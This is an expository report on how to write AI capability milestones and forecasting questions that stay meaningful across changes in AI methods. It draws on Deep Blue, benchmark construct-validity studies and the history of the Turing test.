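# Writing AI capability milestones that stay meaningful when the methods of AI change

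## What a capability milestone is, and the kinds of AI that milestones were written for

A capability milestone is a stated AI achievement that people can forecast and check. Examples include beating the world chess champion and passing a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. People rely on milestones because a chess match has a date and a score, while the changes they want to know about, such as machines becoming able to do most jobs, happen at no obvious moment.

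Anyone who writes a milestone imagines some kind of machine meeting it. Since 1950, researchers have changed their main way of building AI about three times. After each change, AI systems met some of the older milestones without the consequences people had expected, and other milestones remained unmet even though the expected consequences had occurred.

### Chess, 1950 to 1997

In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Claude Shannon explained how to set up a computer to play a fair game of chess. He used chess as an illustration and called the problem "of no importance in itself". He was interested in work that takes some thought but not much, such as designing electrical filters, helping to regulate air traffic or routing long-distance telephone calls. Machines doing thinking work was Shannon's *concern*, which in the rest of this discussion means the thing people want to know about, for which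 a milestone stands in.

A concern is usually too vague to check. *Operationalization* means rewording it so that someone can check it. The economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell made a famous attempt at this in an address that Simon gave to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, published the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Their concern extended beyond the problems computers could already solve, which involved numbers and a clear goal. Most of what executives decide has neither. In one of their examples, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words. Simon and Newell expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

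Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the four predictions that Simon and Newell made for the next ten years. The first was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or something close to them. Only the chess prediction is easy to check, because everyone knows who holds the title. The theorem and music predictions require somebody to judge which theorems are important and which critics count, and Simon and Newell named no judge.

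People who take a chess title as evidence that a system can deal with sick-leave policies are relying on a *linking assumption*, the belief, often unstated, that a system able to meet the milestone would also have the capability of concern. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, stated one openly in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in a passage that Ernest Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent rather than just a chess program, and might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

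Simon and Newell had a more technical reason to expect something similar. No machine can work through every possible chess game, because there are usually estimated to be 10 to the power of 120 of them, a figure Dr. Dobb's repeats. A player therefore has to choose which moves to consider. Strong human players consider very few, and Simon called this ability selectivity. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, Newell and Simon wrote a program that tried to imitate how grandmasters play, taking more than an hour per move. If winning required selectivity, a champion program would have an ability useful far beyond chess.

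The machine that reached this milestone worked differently. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with custom chess hardware, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. It generated possible moves, the replies to those moves and the replies to the replies, scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula its engineers had worked out, and chose the move with the best outcome against the opponent's best play. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it evaluated 200 million positions per second. Christopher Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, put the human rate at about one per second.

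People usually criticize the prediction for being thirty years late, but its wording also caused trouble. Chabris pointed out that Kasparov was still world champion after losing, because the match had not been for the title. Whether the 1957 prediction had come true by then depends on how one reads its clause about the rules. The same six games won the Deep Blue team the $100,000 Fredkin Prize, whose condition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, was only that a computer beat a world champion for the first time. Ambiguity like the prediction's is why forecasting questions now come with *resolution criteria*, written rules that decide whether and when a prediction has come true.

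People learned little about thinking machines in general from the win because the linking assumption had failed. The delay and the wording don't explain this. Davis, writing after Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996, listed what the machine could not do. It could not answer what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could not learn at all. A program could play chess at the highest level and still be no help to the executive with the sick-leave policy. The chess title had become a *stale milestone*, one whose linking assumption no longer holds. Deep Blue's win was a *false alarm*, meaning that someone had met the milestone but the concern had not arrived.

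Simon and Hofstadter disagreed about what had failed. In a New York Times story on the 1996 match, carried by The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon admitted he had not foreseen that a computer would match people through brute force rather than selectivity. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, since the program also discarded useless lines. Two years later, in an email exchange with a computer scientist (Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon rated the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and offered to make them again. Hofstadter instead lowered his opinion of chess, saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

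The most useful interpretation of Deep Blue's win for milestone writers came from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had told students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) rejected the complaint that Deep Blue only searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence must end in small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the steps in a grandmaster's brain would look just as blind if anyone could see them. He considered Deep Blue unintelligent because it was narrow and could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. On this view, an unexpected method does not by itself spoil a milestone. The method matters because it helps predict which other abilities will accompany the achievement, and Deep Blue's skill at chess came with almost no others.

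### Four ways of building AI

In this report, a *paradigm* is the dominant way of building AI in a period. The boundaries are loose, and later systems often borrow from earlier ones, but paradigms differ in where a system's abilities come from.

Symbolic programs dominated AI from the 1950s to the 1980s, and well beyond that in chess. People write the abilities into these programs. Programmers represent a problem as symbols, add rules for manipulating them, and let the computer search for a sequence of steps that leads to a solution. The achievements that seemed most significant were in tasks that educated people find hard. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems from the foundations of mathematics, and *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that one of its proofs was more elegant than the one Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had published. Success in logic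 carried over to very little else, although it was natural to expect that a machine capable of it would soon manage easier things. Each ability needed its own rules, and nobody could write down rules for recognizing a face or following an ordinary conversation.

In the next paradigm, programs learned from practice instead of following written rules. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones, and adjusts itself so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Games suit this method because they keep score and a computer can easily play millions of them. From about 2013 researchers combined it with deep learning, in which a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, processes the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that training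 changes the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes, so that the network finds useful patterns that nobody coded by hand. The company DeepMind used one such method to train programs to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. In 2016 its program AlphaGo, which had studied human games and then played against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The forecaster Paul Saffo had suggested Go as the next "arbitrary measure" after the 1996 chess match. AlphaGo's win seemed more informative than Deep Blue's, since Go has too many possible moves for brute force and AlphaGo had largely taught itself. The learning method was general, but a network trained on Go could play only Go. Many people who wrote milestones in these years assumed that general AI would come through agents learning harder and harder games, and then robots learning in the physical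 world.

Instead, the path led through text, at least for the next stretch. *Pretraining* means training a neural network on an enormous and varied collection of examples before adapting it to a particular use. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its connections are adjusted slightly each time. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model, partly with reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. The same training produces skills such as translating, summarizing and writing code, which nobody builds separately. The chatbots of 2023 could draft a passable sick-leave policy, but they played chess far worse than Deep Blue. People measured such models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and were most impressed by exam results. By the end of 2025, leading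 models scored over 90% on a collection of undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law. A person who passes a law exam can usually do a fair amount of legal work. That link is weaker for a model if its training data may have included the exam questions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap" between test scores and usefulness in practice.

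Since 2024 the leading AI systems have been reasoning models, which increasingly work as agents. To make a reasoning model, developers take a pretrained model and use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, to train it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer, while a reasoning model compared a pencil, a candle and coffee beans and chose the coffee bean. An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The software that connects the model to these tools is called scaffolding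 or a *harness*. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Attention then moved from exam questions to the length and difficulty of the jobs that an agent can finish, and by October 2026 Nathan Benaich, in *The State of AI Report 2026*, was describing agents that do valuable work in software and science. Such achievements are much more relevant to the concern about jobs than a chess title was. They also depend on both the model and its harness, so a new harness can change the result while the model stays the same.

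### Who uses milestones, and what a stale one costs

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people put probabilities and dates on questions, and the site scores them by the resolution criteria. If a question no longer tracks the concern it was written for, the site rewards people for predicting an event that no longer matters, and outsiders may still read the forecast as news about that concern, which can mislead them badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, reports that forecasts of artificial general intelligence based on thresholds like those of Metaculus shrank from fifty years away to five. The study uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some of that change surely reflects faster progress, but it is evidence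 about general intelligence only to the extent that the thresholds still track it.

Researchers who survey experts have a different problem. They need to repeat a question in the same words to see how opinion changes, but an outdated question measures the wrong thing. If they reword it, they can no longer compare the answers with those from earlier years, because wording can change the answers a lot. Sarma and colleagues note that two definitions of advanced AI in a single survey produced median dates 69 years apart.

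Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve, and they commonly tie extra safeguards to the results of capability tests. A false alarm causes expense and delay for a harmless model. A *miss*, in which the concern has arrived but the milestone is still unmet, can lead a company to release a hazardous model without the safeguards. Tests also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach *saturation* within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high to be told apart.

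Lawmakers face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": rules made early may be useless or harmful, but AI may cause harm while lawmakers wait for proof. With a milestone, they can decide now and let the rule take effect when AI reaches a stated level. Sarma and colleagues suggest signals for governments to watch, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. They propose using these signals as occasions to reassess plans, which does little harm if a signal proves misleading. A statute is harder to reverse, so if legislators attach duties to the wrong achievement, those duties will burden firms whose systems pose no special danger, or fail to cover dangerous systems already in use, until the legislature amends the law.

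## Stating the concern and checking that a milestone tracks it

### Choosing the concern

Before attaching a duty or a forecast to an AI achievement, a writer has to decide what people need to know and what they would do differently if they knew it. Asking when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, as many people would, is too vague because AGI has no agreed operational definition. Two people who both expect it in 2032 may expect quite different things. Generality is also the wrong property to focus on, since a narrow system that can break into power grids is more clearly a reason for alarm than a system with a little skill at everything.

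The term *transformative AI* is an attempt to define the concern by its effects. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda on how societies should manage AI, quotes the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky's definition, under which such AI would "precipitate a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The word "precipitate" makes it unclear which systems qualify. Suppose that, if progress stopped today, this year's systems would still bring about such a transition in ten years, and that next year's systems would do it in one. People would credit next year's systems, although this year's were already capable of it. The date of the transition also depends on how fast firms reorganize and what governments allow, so a forecaster has to predict these as well as progress in AI. People can also be slow to recognize what a technology can do.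 Dafoe notes that about ten years passed between the discovery of penicillin and the point when a major funder thought it worth serious investment.

Surveys of AI researchers often use *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is easier to pin down, but machines that do *every* task better would probably arrive after most of what people want to be warned about.

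Critics of these terms would rather forecast something narrower. It could be a specific capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, an impact, such as a rise in unemployment, or a condition for catastrophe, such as AI that its developers can no longer shut down. Forecasting several of these, with their likely order and spacing, may be more useful for planning than forecasting a single date for the endpoint. An impact is closer to what people care about, but it depends on much besides AI. A capability is easier to test because it depends mostly on the system, but the forecaster still has to work out what would follow from it.

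In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord defends vague terms by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot say at which step they enter the cloud, but knowing it is there is reason enough to bring a rope. Ord thinks such concepts help people who are still far away and become less useful as they get close, and that we have already reached the vague boundary of AGI, since an article in Nature has argued that existing systems qualify. For planning, he prefers a threshold of civilizational change, for example that AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable. These examples describe a concern well but would fail as milestones, because nobody could say how long a person must be out of work before the condition counts as permanent, and because the two events might come many years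 apart.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, questions the focus on what AI can do at all, and proposes forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about it. The two can diverge a lot. The forecasts of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which tlevin roughly follows, give a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031, yet Greenblatt places about 40% of the importance of all the decisions after 2036. Someone who treated the date of automation as a deadline for having any influence would plan badly. No judge could rule on when the important decisions had happened, so the proposal does not yield milestones. It is still a good reason to start from a decision when choosing a concern.

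People with different decisions to make need different tests, even when they use the same word. In an example from *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a software engineer and a cognitive scientist both measure a model's mathematical ability. The engineer wants to know whether the model is accurate enough for some application, and the scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. The paper draws on a distinction from social science between the broad idea people start with (the *background concept*), an explicit definition of it (the *systematised concept*), the instrument that measures the concept as defined, and the resulting measurements. Milestone writers tend to skip the definition. Simon and Newell went straight from the problems executives face to the chess title without stating, in a form others could examine, what the two had in common.

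### Dafoe's condition for an accurate indicator

An appendix to Dafoe's agenda has a compact test of whether a milestone tracks its concern. Let E be the important event, or its being close at hand, and let Y be the meeting of the milestone. Dafoe wants two probabilities to be near 1:

- P(Y given E), the probability that AI has met the milestone if the event has occurred. When this is low, misses are common.
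- P(not Y given not E), the probability that the milestone is still unmet if the event has not occurred. When this is low, false alarms are common.

Dafoe mentions two ways a milestone can fail to track the event of concern. Developers may be able to "game" the milestone, reaching it by a route that does not bring the event any closer. The result may also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers have come to treat the target as a symbol and concentrate on it.

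Hofstadter's guess about chess was in effect a claim that P(not Y given not E) was close to 1. Deep Blue's method made that probability far lower, although the wording "beat anyone at chess" had not changed. Both of Dafoe's probabilities depend on both the wording and the methods available to AI developers, so a change of paradigm can make a milestone unreliable even if its wording stays the same.

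An invented example shows how much damage this can do. A ministry wants to know whether AI can do the work of most accountants (E), and its milestone is an AI system passing the professional accountancy exam (Y). The ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that AI can already do the work. It also thinks a system would have a 95% chance of having passed the exam if it could do the work, and a 5% chance if it couldn't.

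In 100 of 1,000 hypothetical situations like the ministry's, AI can do the work, and in 95 of those it has passed the exam. In the other 900 it cannot do the work, but in 45 of those it has still passed. If the ministry hears of a pass, it is in one of 140 situations, and AI can do the work in 95 of them, so the probability of E rises from 10% to about 68%. If there has been no pass, the probability would instead fall to about 0.6%.

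Suppose developers then start training systems on huge collections of text, including textbooks and old exam papers. A system that could not run a client's accounts for a week may now pass, and P(Y given not E) rises to 0.60. AI now passes in 540 of the 900 situations where it cannot do the work, so a pass raises the probability of E only from 10% to about 15%. If the ministry has not noticed the change of method, it will still think a pass raises the probability to 68%.

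The other probability, P(Y given E), can also change. If developers lose interest in exams and nobody enters a system, it might fall to 0.20. The absence of a pass, which used to be almost conclusive evidence against E, would then leave the probability of E at about 8.6%, barely below where it started.

| Invented example, with P(E) = 10% | P(Y given E) | P(Y given not E) | Probability of E if the milestone is met | Probability of E if it is unmet |
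|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the ministry assumed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 68% | 0.6% |
| A new method makes the exam easy | 0.95 | 0.60 | 15% | 1.4% |
| Nobody runs the exam | 0.20 | 0.05 | 31% | 8.6% |

When AI has met a milestone, you can calculate the new odds of E more quickly by multiplying the old odds by the ratio of P(Y given E) to P(Y given not E). In the ministry's original case the ratio is 19, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 19 to 9. After the change of method the ratio is less than 1.6. A ratio near 1 means that the milestone is stale, even if it was carefully worded.

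How close to 1 is close enough depends on how likely the concern was to begin with. If the ministry had started at 1%, the same exam with the same 0.95 and 0.05 would have raised the probability only to about 16%, because most passes would come from the far more common situations in which AI cannot do the work. Milestones for rare and dramatic events therefore have to be much harder to meet by accident than milestones for likely ones.

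A ministry can allow for a paradigm change in advance. Suppose it gives a 25% chance to the arrival of a method that would raise P(Y given not E) to 0.60 and, for simplicity, leave the other numbers unchanged. Averaged over both possibilities, P(Y given not E) is about 0.19, and a pass should raise the probability of E to about 36%. That is roughly half the probability the ministry would reach without this allowance, even though nothing about AI has changed yet.

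Nobody can measure these probabilities directly, because each milestone is met at most once. Estimating them is most useful because it leads people to consider the easiest way to meet the milestone without the concern arriving. It also leads them to ask who would bother to run the test if the concern had arrived, and whether they would publish the result. Even a test that somebody does run can produce a miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose, which makes it hard to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous.

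Some of Dafoe's other requirements conflict with this one. Dafoe would like milestones that might well be met in the near term, because forecasters learn most from events whose probability is close to 50%. But if a concern has a 1% chance of arriving within five years, a milestone that tracks it closely has about the same chance, and seeing it still unmet after five years will teach people very little. The usual solution is to pick a nearer concern that lies on the path to the remote one. Dafoe also wants success at short-range forecasts to be a sign of success at long-range ones, but it may not be if the paradigm changes in between and the causes at work now stop being relevant. Dafoe suggests choosing targets that together cover the different causal routes to an important achievement, which gives some protection because a new method is less likely to spoil all of them at once.

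### Faults in the wording and faults in the link

Dafoe's condition does not cover what goes wrong in practice. The most useful catalogue of these faults is in *How to write good AI forecasting questions + Question Database*, a post by the forecasters Goldhaber and Terraform (a pseudonym) in their series *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*. The post sorts the faults they had found in other people's questions and their own, and introduces an open database of 76 questions about AI progress.

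Two of them concern clarity. *Ambiguity* is the use of terms that readers can take in several ways, such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge". *Underspecification* is leaving out how the judge should decide some possible case. The post's hypothetical example is a question that resolves as true if a reputable journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human listeners. If an article found this for recordings of personnel meetings but the opposite for most other speech, the judge would have no rule for deciding the question.

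Even a clearly worded question can have a *spurious resolution*, in which an event fits the question's wording but not its intention. Suppose someone worried about war asks whether an incident in the South China Sea will cost lives. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat could resolve the question as yes. Similarly, a question about whether a government will nationalize an AI lab could resolve as yes if the United States took over General Motors for reasons related to cars and acquired its self-driving research division as a result.

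In a *trivial pathway*, the answer depends mainly on something unrelated to the concern. The post's best example involves Dota 2, an online team game. OpenAI had trained reinforcement-learning agents to play it, and forecasters might try to predict how sample-efficient the best agent would be in 2020, meaning how little practice it would need. The interesting uncertainty is how fast learning methods improve in games where players see only part of what is going on. But a forecaster who wanted a good score would do best to ignore that and work out whether OpenAI was going to build another agent. A question about the game Angry Birds had the same weakness. So few people were working on its yearly AI competition that results had even got worse over the years, and the answer depended on whether a competent team would take an interest.

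*Badly set parameters* are numbers that make a question uninformative. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may be far later than the date when it can do 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs that nobody was asking about. A question whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in 2021 has an obvious answer. (The post lists a sixth fault, scoring rules that reward dishonesty. A forecaster loses nothing by giving the lowest possible probability to the end of the world, since no one would be left to collect on a higher one.)

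A change of paradigm makes trivial pathways and spurious resolutions much worse, which changes both of Dafoe's probabilities. Researchers who have switched to language models have little reason to train another Dota 2 agent, even if that has become easy, so they don't run the test and P(Y given E) falls. New methods also create ways to satisfy a milestone's wording that its writer didn't foresee, which raises P(Y given not E). Brute-force search was one such way in chess.

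Milestones also become more ambiguous, because the meaning of technical terms depends on the AI systems in use at the time. "No hardcoded knowledge" was clear when an agent learned a game from pixels. A pretrained model's training data may include players' guides to Angry Birds, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as hardcoded knowledge. A good judge can often settle such a dispute by asking what the writer meant. A test that nobody runs is harder to judge, although the post suggests a resolution rule with three routes to a positive answer that would help. Numerical thresholds also become outdated, but writers can expect saturation and set them accordingly.

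Even careful writers get the wording wrong fairly often. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They built a system of AI agents that proposed, refined and filtered questions, and it produced 1,499. An expert checked 100 of these by hand and found that three needed annulling, from which they estimate a rate of about 4%. In one case a government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the named sources did not publish the required figures.

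These rates are weak evidence of how often milestones go stale. The machine-written questions all closed within about three months, which is too short for much to change. A site also annuls a question only when nobody can answer it properly, so a question that has a clear answer but no longer tracks its concern still resolves and is scored as usual.

### Construct validity

Many recent milestones are benchmark scores, such as 90% on a test of reasoning. Such a milestone tracks the concern only if the score reflects reasoning ability and an AI with that ability would raise the concern. Psychologists, who cannot observe intelligence or personality directly either, have studied the link between score and ability for decades. They use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure.

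*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the question for language models, started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Experts, 29 in all, read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what ability its makers wanted to measure, what tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded from the scores.

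Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability in question, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27.0%, the makers chose questions at least partly because they were easy to get, which can subtly distort results. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for example, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score on it does not show that a model can handle harder numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues set a low bar for such evidence, counting even papers in which the makers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding involved judgment, and two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out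 benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so its findings may not apply to the tests in company announcements.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to by comparing how 56 of them ranked 53 models. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank the models in much the same order, and a knowledge benchmark should rank them somewhat differently. But after eight benchmarks were dropped for technical reasons, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. The scoring method often mattered more than the subject. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

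Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, lines up better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. An anti-discrimination law that required a minimum BBQ accuracy would therefore largely reward better reasoning. The same method can also support a benchmark. Scores on one that measures whether models refuse harmless requests lined up far better with other benchmarks of its type than with any capability benchmark.

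Capability benchmarks are hard to tell apart partly because newer and larger models tend to do better on all of them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from a table of scores with standard statistical methods are often stand-ins for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found something similar for release dates on a public leaderboard from July 2026. Zhu also tested whether the leaderboard's four economic benchmarks, which were meant to resemble paid professional work or long tasks with tools, measured anything distinct. Across the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the economic ones did not form a group of their own. In a second test, however, several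 underlying factors predicted a model's score on a held-out economic benchmark slightly better than one general factor did, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test the claim is based on.

Correlations this strong can mislead a milestone writer, because they come from models that developers have built in much the same way. As long as all the leading models improve together, almost any benchmark looks like a good indicator of almost any ability, including the one behind the concern. A system built differently could excel at one test and fail all the rest, as Deep Blue would have done.

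The formal name for what is missing is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against judging AI by human tests, explain it with a simple model in which the answer to test item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, λ_i is how strongly answers to item i depend on that trait, α_i is a baseline and ε_i is noise. A test is invariant across groups if, among individuals with the same level of the trait, the distribution of answers does not depend on the group. Makers of psychological tests estimate the λs from a sample of people, so they have no grounds for assuming that the same values hold for a language model. In the paper's analogy, a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but nobody would take a zero to mean that the robot had died.

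Invariance can fail between AI systems too. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal questions will raise a model's average score considerably, but Sühr and colleagues say it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. Their example concerns models trained on different data. Systems from different paradigms differ more, so there is even less reason to expect a score to mean the same thing across them.

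The strongest case for benchmarks is that they rank models reliably. Sühr and colleagues accept this, provided the models have learned from the same data. When researchers rebuilt the test set of the image benchmark ImageNet from scratch, the models came out in nearly the same order as before, but their accuracy changed a good deal. Most milestones are defined by a score rather than a rank, so they depend on the less stable of the two results.

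The public is especially likely to misread scores on exams written for people. Sühr and colleagues link the publicity about language models and the bar exam to misplaced trust. In their example, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented.

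## Using imitation of a human as the test: the Turing test since 1950

People have used the Turing test as a milestone for machine intelligence for over seventy years. Unlike a bar exam, it has no answer key, and people have announced passes for systems as different as a chatbot with scripted replies and a language model.

### What Turing proposed in 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which Turing called absurd. He replaced the question with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator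 would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Turing proposed the game as a way to test whether machines can think. It relied on the assumption that nothing can keep up a human-like conversation without being able to think in general. An interrogator may ask about love, mathematics, chess or poetry and follow up any weak answer, so a machine with one narrow skill should soon fail. Turing also argued from fairness that if nobody can tell the machine from the person, it is hard to justify calling only the person intelligent.

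Most people who have run the test since then have simplified it. Each *witness*, whether machine or human, tries to persuade the interrogator that it is human. In the three-party version, the interrogator questions a machine and a human at the same time and decides which is the human. In the two-party version, which is easier to organize, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human.

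*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) quotes the forecast in Turing's paper that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Many people have taken this to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges, even though most judges would still recognize it. But *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a personal version of the game, points out that these figures belong to the forecast. Turing's criterion was that the interrogator should be wrong as often as in the game with two people.

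### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a symbolic program that looked for patterns in what the user typed and filled in a prepared reply. In its best-known script it played a psychotherapist, who can turn almost any statement into a question without knowing anything about the subject. PARRY, a program of the early 1970s, played a patient with schizophrenia, so a reply that made no sense could pass for a symptom. Both programs showed that a well-chosen character could make up for much of a program's lack of understanding. Users credited ELIZA with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. According to *Who are you?*, Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for Turing's test.

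In 1990 the businessman Hugh Loebner agreed to fund a yearly contest with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies. Stuart Shieber, who refereed the first one, recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that Loebner demanded only that the contest be held every year and a prize be awarded each time. This meant there would always be a winner, however poor the programs were. Judges also had to keep to a set subject at each terminal, as Education Week (1993) reported, and in 1992 several judges mistook a program for a person. The limit on subjects undermined the linking assumption, because a programmer can prepare for questions about a single topic. The organizers dropped the limit in 1995.

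The judges gave the most human-like program a bronze medal and, in most years, two or three thousand dollars, even if it had fooled nobody. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program could win a silver medal and $25,000 by fooling half the judges in a text conversation. For the gold medal and $100,000, it also had to sound and look like a person. Salon (2003) called the criteria for gold "a little vague" and reported that academics were boycotting the contest. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky dismissed the contest as a publicity stunt.

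The finals later became more demanding. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from 2023, describes the 2018 format, in which each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person in each of four rounds. The winner that year, a chatbot called Mitsuku, did not come close to winning silver. The organizers held a contest without judges in 2019 and then gave up, so the best-known regular Turing test ended just before language models became good enough to be worth entering. Nobody had won silver or gold, although the silver standard is still one of several criteria in a Metaculus question on general AI.

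Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers developed in Saint Petersburg in 2001, twice came second in the Loebner Prize. It played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges were ready to forgive bad grammar and gaps in general knowledge. It convinced 29% of the judges at a contest in 2012 and 33% at another in June 2014, after which the organizer, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. The two results differ by only four percentage points but fall on either side of 30%, a threshold that Turing had not proposed as a pass mark. Like Deep Blue's win, this was a false alarm, but it was less impressive because Deep Blue could actually play chess.

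### Language models and the experiments of Jones and Bergen

Language models broke the link in a different way. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate people, which is close to training it for the test itself. Developers then partly undid this imitation by teaching chatbots to be thorough and polite and to admit to being AI, which makes them easy to spot in Turing's game.

A model's success in a Turing test depends heavily on its instructions, as Jones and Bergen found in their first experiment, a two-party test on a public website. Players came through social media and had up to five minutes with each witness, and 4,730 games remained after exclusions. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, compared with 66% for real people. The 6% figure is rough because it comes from only 18 games. The best prompt described a young,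 sassy person who types in lowercase, makes spelling mistakes and is bad at math. ELIZA scored 22%, more than any version of GPT-3.5, partly because some interrogators thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

The second experiment was better controlled. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited 500 participants, who each played one five-minute game. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The researchers counted GPT-4's result as a pass because it was statistically no different from chance. Interrogators who weren't trying could produce the same result, so the researchers had also required in advance that interrogators do clearly better than chance at spotting ELIZA, which they did. Yet GPT-4 still seemed human significantly less often than real people did, which shows that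 a machine can reach 50% in a two-party test and still be easier to tell from a human than a real person is.

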